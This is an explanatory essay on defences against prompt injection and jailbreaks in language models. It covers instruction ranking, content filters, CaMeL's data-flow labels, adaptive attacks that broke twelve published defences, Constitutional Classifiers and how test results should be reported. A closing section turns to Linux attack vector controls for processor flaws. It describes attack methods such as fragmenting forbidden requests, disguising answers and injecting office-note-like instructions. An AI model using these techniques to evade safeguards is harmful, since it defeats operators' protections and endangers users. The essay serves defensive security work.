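One approach leaves everything in a single prompt but teaches the model which parts to obey. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the system prompt highest, the user's message second, and text from tools or web pages lowest. They trained a model on examples in which a lower-ranked instruction either agreed or conflicted with a higher-ranked one. When the two conflicted, they rewarded the model for answering as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The trained model resisted attacks better, including jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

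Ranking addresses both kinds of prompt injection, since a user's message ranks below the system prompt and a web page ranks below both. Marking untrusted passages can also help. David C mentions that Microsoft made injection harder by marking data sections as separate from instructions, and that even enclosing outside text in XML tags has some effect.

Ranking instructions by their source cannot resolve three kinds of attack, however well the model has learned the ranking. A jailbreak may break a rule that the model learned in training but that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it may not conflict with any other instruction there. An attacker who writes the system prompt, as any developer who rents access to a model can, already has the highest rank among those who write the prompt. A false statement in a CV contains no instruction to rank.

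Users also ask models to follow other people's instructions. If someone writes "do what my manager asks in this email", the user has given the email's requests some authority, and the model has to judge how much. The user may have meant for the model to pay the manager's invoice, but probably not to send the manager every file on the computer. A strict ranking that made the model ignore all instructions in emails would leave it unable to do this task.

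Ranking is still useful because it needs no list of bad phrases and works across many applications at once. It makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out, which may be enough for a chatbot with little access to anything.

### Filters, and the harmless sentence

A second approach uses a classifier, often another language model, to check the main model's inputs or outputs. The application blocks any text the classifier rejects. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen out requests for help with dangerous weapons and answers that provide it.

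A filter of that sort checks subject matter, which suits jailbreaks because a request for nerve gas is objectionable whoever sends it. A filter on the model's answers also doesn't need to detect the trick. It can block an answer containing the recipe whether the user asked openly, used a role-play or uploaded a document.

The same filter can miss an injection completely, because the injected text may be harmless in itself. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a normal thing for a user to tell an assistant. It becomes an attack when it comes from a web page that the user only wanted summarised. The point can be put as a small proof. Let x be the sentence and let f(x) be the verdict of a filter that sees only the sentence. The right verdicts are

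allow, if the user wrote x;
block, if a stranger's web page contains x.

The filter's output f(x) must be the same in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More training doesn't help, because the information the filter needs isn't in x. A team that installed a filter for harmful requests and recorded prompt injection as covered would have defined the class too broadly, even if the filter always judged harm correctly.

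Developers can give the classifier more information, such as where the text came from and what the user asked for. Many products check outside content specifically for instructions. This removes the proof's assumption, but it is still difficult to judge which instructions are malicious, because documents are full of innocent ones. Recipes tell people to heat the oven, and colleagues' emails ask for reports by Friday. Deleting all of these would ruin the summaries, so a filter would have to distinguish a colleague's request from an attacker's imitation of one.

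NIST also warns that these detectors may have correlated failures with the models they monitor. If both are language models, an odd encoding or clever framing that misleads the monitored model may also mislead the detector. The detector then adds little protection, as with the processor defences that shared an assumption.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The remaining approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and restrict what it can do if it is. OWASP now recommends this as the most effective way to deal with prompt injection, and the NCSC asks developers to put more weight on safeguards that don't use an LLM than on keeping malicious text out.

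A simple version came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. When a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. A shop's chatbot would look up orders with the logged-in customer's permissions. Even if the customer overrode the system prompt, they couldn't see anyone else's orders, because the database would block the request. This deals with the most damaging kind of direct injection without any need to judge wording. The rule is more limiting in other settings, because an assistant that has just read a stranger's email would lose access to the user's files and outgoing mail, which may be why the user wanted an assistant.

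Willison makes a similar argument in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which says an agent is exposed to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these blocks a step the theft requires. That is a sound basis for grouping attacks, provided the class is limited to theft of private data by injected text, because an agent that can't communicate with outsiders could still delete its user's files.

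### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is meant to keep such an agent useful while controlling where its data goes. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. CaMeL uses two models and an **interpreter**, an ordinary program that runs code.

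In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
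2. The interpreter starts to run this program.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, a "quarantined" model reads them and returns the address and the name. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written in code. If the policy doesn't allow this document to go to this address, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

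The first three steps prevent hidden text in the notes from adding a new action, because the model that plans the actions never sees the notes. A two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 already achieved much of this. But an attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own, and the original plan would then deliver the document to them. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this. In programming terms, separating the models protects the control flow (which actions happen, and in what order), and the labels protect the data flow (which values go where).

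This meets the four premises much better than a filter does. All tool calls pass through the interpreter, so the policy can be enforced in one place. The labels stay with the data, so summarizing an untrusted value doesn't make it trusted. The interpreter's decisions don't depend on the wording of the attack, so there is the same kind of reason to expect protection from undiscovered variants as there is with placeholders in SQL.

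AgentDojo is a set of tasks that measures how well agents resist text injected into the data their tools return. CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks with what its paper calls provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a defence that constrains every action, though the results are for the models and office-style tasks of early 2025.

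CaMeL's design guarantees that the interpreter applies the policy, so its "provable" protection is only as good as that policy. If the policy allows sending any document to any address in the user's contacts, an attacker among those contacts can still receive one. The 77% measures usefulness, not the share of attacks that CaMeL stops.

### What CaMeL leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. When a policy can't decide, CaMeL asks the user, and people who are asked too often start approving requests without reading them. The paper also describes side channels, like those used in attacks on processors. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of some secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits, even though the agent never sends it.

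The paper also excludes attacks that change only the text of an answer. If an instruction in an email makes the quarantined model summarise the email falsely, and the summary goes only to the user, the user reads something untrue even though no tool has done anything forbidden and the labels are correct.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a shop can't assume its customers' requests are trustworthy. The shop would still need to limit its chatbot's access to what each customer is authorized to use.

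Other designs restrict the model more tightly and suit narrower jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects several. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees what they return, so text in the results can't influence it. In another, a separate run of the model reads each document and returns a small result of a fixed kind. If a recruiter used the second pattern, a malicious CV couldn't change the other candidates' scores.

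A document containing an injected prompt could still change its own score. The model can only return a number, but the attacker wants a high number, so the attack succeeds within the permitted output. Limiting the model's tools can't prevent this without also preventing the scoring.

### Harmful answers and wrong answers

The same reasoning explains why restricting an agent's actions does nothing about jailbreaks. A chatbot with no tools can still tell a user how to make a poison. The harm is in the answer itself, and the chatbot has to be able to answer users. Preventing this requires judging the content of the answer, through training, a filter or both. CaMeL avoids judging content by checking where data comes from and where it goes.

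Grouping attacks by remedy therefore requires at least three categories, based on what the attack produces: answers that the model should refuse to anyone, actions that the application shouldn't take, and answers of a permitted kind that an attacker has made wrong. The last two are both in the second column of the earlier table, and most taxonomies also put both under prompt injection.

| Attack | Training to rank instructions | Filter for harmful content | Limits on actions |
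|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for directions for making a weapon | May help, but the prompt may hold no conflicting rule | Aimed at this | No effect |
| A customer makes a chatbot look up other people's orders | Less likely to succeed | Usually misses it | Stop it if the chatbot has only the customer's rights |
| A web page makes an agent forward mail | Less likely to succeed | Usually misses it | Stop it if the policy forbids that recipient |
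| A planted document makes an assistant give dangerous advice | Less likely to succeed | Can catch the advice | No effect |
| A CV raises its own score | Less likely to succeed if the text gives an order | Misses it | No effect on that score |

Trained ranking, the first column, only improves the odds of resisting an attack, though a team may be tempted to treat it as the shared mitigation for everything because it helps in every row. Limits on actions provide a guarantee in two rows and no protection in the others. An agent that reads strangers' documents and also answers the public needs both, plus a filter, and its owner should record each row separately.

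The last row has the weakest protection, and it is easy to overlook because the application runs normally, no data leaves, and the recruiter sees a plausible score. Showing the model only the text that a person would see removes hidden instructions but not false claims, which recruiters had to check long before they used LLMs. A company could use the score to decide which CVs someone reads first, and leave the rejections to that person. If it wants the model to reject people without human review, the NCSC's advice about unsuitable uses applies.

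## Testing an AI defence against a whole class of attacks

Training and filters make attacks on a language model less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, so a team that relies on them has to measure how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts that achieve their goal against a given defence. Testers collect attempts from several **attack families**, each using one technique, such as role-play or writing in code. If they report a single rate for all the families, it can be low even though one family works most of the time.

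### What an average leaves out

Suppose a team tests a filter with 100 attempts from each of ten families. Nine families succeed 1% of the time and the tenth succeeds 60% of the time. The pooled rate is

(9 × 1% + 60%) ÷ 10 = 6.9%.

An attacker who finds out which family works best can use only that one, and will succeed 60% of the time, or about 94% of the time with three independent attempts. If the team records the whole class as covered because the filter stops 93% of attacks, the record will hide the tenth family.

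The pooled rate also depends on the mix of attempts. With 990 attempts from the nine weak families and 10 from the strong one, the same filter would have had a pooled rate of about 1.6%. A developer can therefore improve the rate by testing more attacks that already fail, without improving the defence.

The notation for coverage needs a small change to handle defences that work only some of the time. Let r(f) be the success rate of family f, and let t be the highest rate the team is willing to accept. The filter covers the class only if

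r(f) ≤ t for every family f in V.

The pooled rate is a weighted average of these rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the pooled rate is above t, at least one family gets through too often, but a family can also get through too often when the pooled rate is below t.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose that none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

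p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call that value of p a 95% confidence limit. For 1,000 attempts it is about 0.3%, but that limit applies only to the average across families. Each family had 100 attempts, so its own limit is about 3%. If one family succeeded 3% of the time and the other nine never did, the average would still be 0.3%. Someone who automated 100 attempts from that family would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To bring every family's limit to 0.3%, the team would need 1,000 attempts per family, or 10,000 in all.

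### Two ways to limit a small change

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into a similar problem before chatbots were common. An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines one for a classifier f and an input x with the correct label y as a point

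x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. A claim that a classifier is robust has to state both ε and how size is measured, because different measures allow different changes.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 inputs, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. One possible rule lets an attacker change every input by up to 8/255. Another limits the Euclidean size of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5.

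| | Limit of 8/255 per input | Euclidean limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single input | 0.031 | 0.5, about 16 times as much |
| Largest equal change to all 3,072 inputs | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Euclidean size of that equal change | 1.74 | 0.5 |

Each rule allows some changes that the other forbids. The Euclidean rule allows an attacker to turn a mid-grey value completely black, and the per-input rule allows a shift of the whole image more than three times as large as the Euclidean rule permits. Even a mathematical proof that a classifier resists every change allowed by one rule would not cover some changes allowed by the other.

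The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) says this can "overfit" to the kind of change used in training, leaving the classifier weak against other kinds. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained on several kinds at once and found a clear trade-off. Their classifiers narrowed the gap but did not reach competitive robustness to more than one kind of attack, and the computation needed for training grew in proportion to the number of kinds. Later methods did better. For example, *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) claimed the best results up to that time.

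The choice of limit doesn't always matter. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used both kinds of limit to attack models that predict brain responses to images, and the results were highly consistent. This consistency supports the study's conclusions about which models are more stable, but it doesn't show that a defence trained on one kind of change would stop the other.

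Language is harder because a short edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Nobody has a measure of edit size that would let a tester define the class as "all changes up to ε". Testers use lists of known attacks instead, but passing those attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it first.

### Attackers who know the defence

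An **adaptive attack** is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

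The method is a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text should bring the model closer to the attacker's goal.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for high scores.
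- Search has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far.
- Human red-teaming leaves the work to people, in this case more than 500 contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes.

They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks that CaMeL's designers also used. Developers can add seven of the eight defences to an existing model, and the table shows how those seven performed against AgentDojo's standard attack template and against the adaptive search.

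| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
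| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given all eight setups the same perfect score. The confidence limit from the ten-family example would not have helped, because it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

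The five defences outside the table did no better. MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence tested on AgentDojo, is a model trained to resist injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on the standard attacks, but the search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, both of which are defences against jailbreaks. They also succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text has distracted a second model from a secret task.

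Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so the filters missed them. PIGuard was the most effective filter against the attacks, but Gemini completed only 39% of its normal tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

The percentages for the two attacks measure slightly different things. The standard attack uses one fixed template, whereas the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The adaptive figures therefore give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 800 queries, not the chance that a single message does. The search often needed far fewer queries than that, with the median number before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across the setups in the table.

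The human contest shows that the success rate per submission is the wrong measure for an application's owner who cares whether anyone will get in. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut that rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. But in all 29 scenarios where the team could compare people with the search, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that some real attackers lack, including large computing budgets and, when attacking filters, access to the confidence score behind each decision. This is normal in security research, since a defence that works only while attackers lack resources or knowledge may not last. But a company that hides those scores and suspends accounts after repeated attempts would probably see fewer successful attacks. The researchers also accept that filters are useful against less skilled attackers.

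They left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise an attack, but not against limiting what a successful attack can do.

### From known jailbreaks to new ones

If a defence learns from known attacks, its developers need to find out whether it also works against new ones. A new attack can be anything from a new prompt written by a familiar method to a technique that nobody has used before.

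Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested the easier end of this range. They gave a language model one successful example from each of six jailbreak families and had it attempt up to 1,000 imitations per family. They used the results to improve a filter on the user's input. Their best method, which retrained the filter, cut the success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen. The combined success rate was 1.3%, and would have been about 12% without the imitations.

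These unseen variants still came from the six known families. In the family that disguises requests in code, for example, the filter was trained on two codes and tested on a third. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can learn more than its exact training examples, but it didn't test the filter on a seventh family. The main results also average over the six families, although an appendix plots each separately.

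Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the known attacks. With one example per family, these patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost more of their effect on unseen variants than the retrained filter did. Testing only familiar variants would have understated the difference between the two methods.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where harm requires long use of a jailbroken model better than cases where a single answer could cause serious damage. They add that attackers who know how the filter learns may design attacks that evade it.

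### Holding back whole techniques

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a harder test. Their system starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write training examples, which the developers then translate, reword and put into the style of known jailbreaks. In the finished system, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

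For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques not included in this process, some of them entirely new. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. This result supports a broader claim than a test on new variants of known families would, but it is still an average across all the attempts.

The researchers also hired people to attack an earlier prototype by looking for a **universal jailbreak**, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about weapons, and nobody found a strategy that answered all ten. But this prototype was much too strict for normal use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

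Some questions were much easier to get answered than others. The hardest was answered in four of the participants' reports and the easiest in more than 30. Pooling the questions would have hidden this difference, just as pooling attack families hides the differences between them.

The classifier flagged the harmful answers in one report, but an error in the surrounding software let the model send up to 128 more tokens before it stopped. The report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error, because the classifier's coverage depended on how the engineers had connected it to the model.

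Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public trial that followed in February. None of the 339 participants got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for suspicious words. Sharma and colleagues had included codes in their automated tests, so testing a defence against a family of attacks doesn't guarantee that it will stop every variant.

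Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's choice makes sense for a weapon that takes many steps to build. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but warn that real steps aren't independent or equally difficult. Willison's objection is stronger where one answer is enough to cause harm. In either case, a developer can learn from a partial jailbreak what to repair next.

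### What the first classifiers missed

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two kinds of attack that got past the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request among harmless material so that the input classifier doesn't flag it, and the model puts the pieces back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that it is recognisably harmful only when read alongside the question. The output classifier, which checks only the answer, doesn't flag it.

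The second weakness has the same cause as the failure of the filter that couldn't distinguish a user's sentence from a stranger's, so Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifier's input. Their "exchange classifier" processes the answer together with the question and checks repeatedly while the model is writing. This also helps against reconstruction, because the pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them.

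Later versions of the system use less compute. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model it protects. The table gives the results of paid human attacks on each design. An attack is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

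| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates fall as expected, but there were few successful attacks. If the final version had been as weak as the original design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways. The original design protected a different Claude model from the later ones, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties before testing the two-stage version. The comparison gives only one rate per design, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction and obfuscation became rarer to the same extent.

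The results for universal jailbreaks also depend on who was testing. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions under the original design, and one did against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage version. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the ICLR 2026 conference listing presents that result as protection against universal jailbreaks, but a footnote in the full paper adds that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final version after an estimated 1,736 hours.

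Some successful attacks are more useful to the attacker than others. Disguising questions and answers makes a model less capable, so Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A defence that forces attackers to use the method that lowers accuracy more has reduced the danger, even if it hasn't stopped them. The difference between the two attacks also suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

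The final design can be used to check whether two defences fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings were less similar to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings were to each other, and combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The developers could therefore measure the overlap in advance, whereas the makers of processor defences discovered a shared weakness only through an attack. However, the measurement used a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges, and an attacker who adapts to the combination might find an attack that gets past both.

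### What a test report should include

A developer who claims that a defence covers a whole class of attacks should first report results for the attack family it handles worst, then the average. They should give the number of attempts and successes for each family, because a 0% success rate means little without the number of attempts. They should also report results separately for each setting. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on a chatbot with preset questions, and they say this leaves open how well the classifiers would work elsewhere, for example in an agent that reads web pages.

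The worst family's success rate can also mislead if the families are small. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 attempts into 100 families of ten, and every family has a true success rate of 1%. There is about a 35% chance that at least one family will show two or more successes by luck alone, which would put its measured rate at 20% or higher. The tester should run more attempts on any family that stands out before drawing conclusions. Choosing the families before seeing the results also prevents someone from redrawing the boundaries to hide a bad one.

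Developers should report which attacks they held back during training. Tests on new prompts from a known variant, new variants of a known family and new families support different claims, and a single figure for "unseen attacks" could refer to any of them. A developer with ten families can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each family has been held out once. The lowest score gives some idea of how the defence might handle an unforeseen family, though attackers may invent one that differs more from the families used in training.

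Adaptive tests should come last, after the developer has finished the defence, and the attackers should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated methods, and advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences. The test report should give the attackers' budget, what they could observe, and whether success means breaking the defence with a single message or once within several hundred tries.

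Someone also has to check the grading, because errors can lead testers to record a variant that doesn't exist or overlook a real one. In Sharma and colleagues' contest, many high-scoring reports relied on harmless rewording or very long answers that met the automated grader's criteria without giving much dangerous help. The grader in Anthropic's public trial could miss successful attacks because it refused to assess about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for one question.

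Readers can apply the same standards to system cards, in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 as an example of testing with a fixed set of known prompts. A low attack success rate on such a test helps confirm that old attacks haven't started working again, but a customer can't infer from it how the model will fare against someone who has read the card and is trying to get past the defence.

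A basic objection to all of this is that no finite test can cover an open class. Testing ten families, or a hundred, can't establish the premise for variants that nobody has found, and a developer might spend heavily on testing and still have an outsider break the defence the next day. Nasr and colleagues agree that experiments can't prove a defence robust. In their view, researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

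Because of this objection, a developer can't write "jailbreaks: covered" on the strength of a test, but testing is still useful. One successful attack disproves a claim of coverage, and adaptive tests found such attacks for all twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. A developer can also make a narrower claim that a test can support, such as "no success in 1,000 attempts from each of these ten families, against this version, on this date". A customer who reads that entry knows which attacks the developer tried, and has a reason to ask for a new test when a new family appears or the model changes.

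## What grouping and splitting cost

Testing ten attack families with 1,000 attempts each takes time and money, and so does maintaining a separate defence for every family that gets through. Grouping avoids some of this work. It also lets a vendor release one broad defence before anyone has analysed every variant, as Weimer did for bash, and gives administrators fewer settings to misconfigure.

Splitting makes records more accurate. Linux reports a separate status for SRSO, its name for the flaw behind the Inception attack. The Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)* lists "Vulnerable: Safe RET, no microcode" as one possible status. An administrator who sees it knows that Safe RET protects the kernel but one program may still be able to attack another. The Safe RET weakness that interrupt injection exploits now has its own ID, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68480*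 shows, so a team can track that repair separately. Splitting also lets testers concentrate on the variants most likely to get through, and lets owners turn on a slow defence only where they need it.

### Five switches for eighteen flaws

Linux developers have found a way to get some of the benefits of both grouping and splitting. By 2024 the kernel had more than a dozen start-up options for processor flaws of this kind. In *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations*, Kaplan (2024) said it took a security expert to understand them all and know when to turn them off. In his slides, AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), he proposed instead asking administrators how they use the machine. Administrators are more likely to know whether strangers run programs on it than whether it needs a defence against Retbleed. Turning off defences they don't need makes the machine run faster.

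Linux 6.17 introduced these **attack vector controls** in 2025. Torvalds accepted them in *Merge tag 'x86_bugs_for_v6.17_rc1'*, which includes a summary where Petkov called them "a lot friendlier" than choosing mitigations one by one. Administrators choose which of five boundaries to defend, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* suggests when each can be left undefended.

| Boundary | The attack | When an administrator might turn the defences off |
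|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program reads the kernel's memory | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| User-to-user | A program steals data from another program | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine steals data from the software that runs it | The machine runs no untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine steals data from another | The machine runs no untrusted virtual machines, or only one virtual machine |
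| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine attacks code that shares its core through hyperthreading | The system keeps untrusted work from sharing a core |

By default, Linux defends all five boundaries, but it leaves hyperthreading on, which some cross-thread attacks can exploit. The option `mitigations=auto,no_guest_host,no_guest_guest` turns off the guest-to-host and guest-to-guest defenses and keeps the rest.

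The controls group the settings but keep the defences separate. In the first version of the patches (Kaplan, *x86/bugs*), the kernel selects a mitigation for each flaw, adjusts it if the choice for another flaw affects it, and then applies it. The current documentation lists 18 flaws and the boundaries each one crosses. If an administrator defends a boundary, the kernel turns on the default mitigation for every listed flaw that crosses it and affects the processor. Defence against the class "attacks on the kernel by user programs" therefore relies on many mitigations, and developers can repair or replace one without changing the others.

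SRSO is a case where it helps to keep the defences separate. Safe RET protects the kernel from programs and the host from its guests, while a microcode update that extends IBPB protects programs from each other and guests from each other. The kernel can leave out Safe RET if the administrator only needs protection between programs and between guests.

Options for individual flaws override the boundary settings. `retbleed=off` turns off the Retbleed mitigation even if the administrator defends every boundary, and an option for one flaw can turn its mitigation back on under `mitigations=off`. This is useful for an expert who knows that one defence is too slow for a particular program. But if an administrator forgets to remove `retbleed=off` from an old start-up file, the machine stays exposed to Retbleed whatever boundaries they choose.

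Pawan Gupta, an Intel engineer, questioned how much speed administrators would gain, because few flaws cross only one boundary. The current table supports his point, since turning off user-to-kernel defences while leaving the other four on removes the mitigations for only two of the 18 flaws, Meltdown and Spectre variant 1. The other flaws that cross this boundary also cross another, so the kernel keeps their mitigations. Administrators may therefore need to turn off the defences for several boundaries to gain much speed. Gupta suggested putting the switches at the points in the kernel where each mitigation runs, which would allow finer control.

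### Choosing the wrong boundaries

An administrator who turns off protection at a boundary by mistake can lose several mitigations at once. Suppose the owner of a single-user machine turns off protection at both user boundaries and later gives a colleague an account. The colleague's programs can now try attacks on the kernel and on the owner's programs that the default settings would have blocked.

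The boundaries also depend on each other. The kernel's memory map includes all of the machine's physical memory, so a program that can read kernel memory can find other programs' data there. Defending the user-to-user boundary but not the user-to-kernel one therefore leaves programs' data exposed to each other. The same applies to guest-to-guest and guest-to-host. Kaplan (2025) explained in *Documentation/x86* that he kept the settings separate anyway because the kernel controls what code runs inside it, so new defences could lower the risk to the kernel over time. The risk to ordinary programs is less likely to change.

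Developers can also assign a flaw to the wrong boundaries. Kaplan's 2024 slides listed SRSO only under user-to-kernel and guest-to-host, and the table had not changed when Torvalds merged the controls. Kaplan (2025) then added user-to-user and guest-to-guest because SRSO could, in theory, cross those boundaries too. Without the correction, someone who defended only the two added boundaries would have had no SRSO mitigation. In August, Petkov (2025, *x86/bugs*) sent a fix because the controls also omitted SSB, the kernel's name for the Spectre-STL attack. Developers had both corrections ready before the final release of 6.17, but the SRSO error had survived for about ten months in a table that several experts could check.

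The controls make it easier to respond to new flaws. Developers add each new flaw to the table, so an administrator who updates the kernel gets the right mitigation without learning the flaw's name. But if the administrator has mistakenly left a boundary undefended, the machine will also lack defences against new flaws that cross it. Kaplan (2025), in *Dynamic mitigations*, proposed letting administrators change mitigations without restarting, which would make such a mistake easier to correct. Switching took about 50 milliseconds on his test server. The proposal would also help when a vendor finds a fault in one mitigation and recommends another.

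### How much speed the defences cost

Branch Privilege Injection, the 2025 attack that bypassed eIBRS, has both microcode and software remedies. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes the researchers' measurements of each. The table also includes two remedies for VMSCAPE, a 2025 attack in which a virtual machine steals data from the program that runs it.

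| Remedy | Where the researchers or developers measured it | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode update for Branch Privilege Injection | Intel Alder Lake | Up to 2.7% slower |
| Software alternatives for Branch Privilege Injection | Several Intel processors | 1.6% to 8.3% slower |
| IBPB for VMSCAPE | 21 network tests on Intel Emerald Rapids | From 12.5% slower to 3.5% faster |
| Clearing branch history for VMSCAPE | The same 21 tests | From 3.8% slower to 1.3% faster |

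Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown from the microcode update, with results on standard benchmarks staying within normal run-to-run variation. It also describes microbenchmarks, which repeat one small operation such as a system call, as artificial. Both accounts could be right, because according to CyberInsider the 2.7% comes from lmbench, a collection of microbenchmarks. A company whose programs make constant system calls may notice a slowdown that most others won't.

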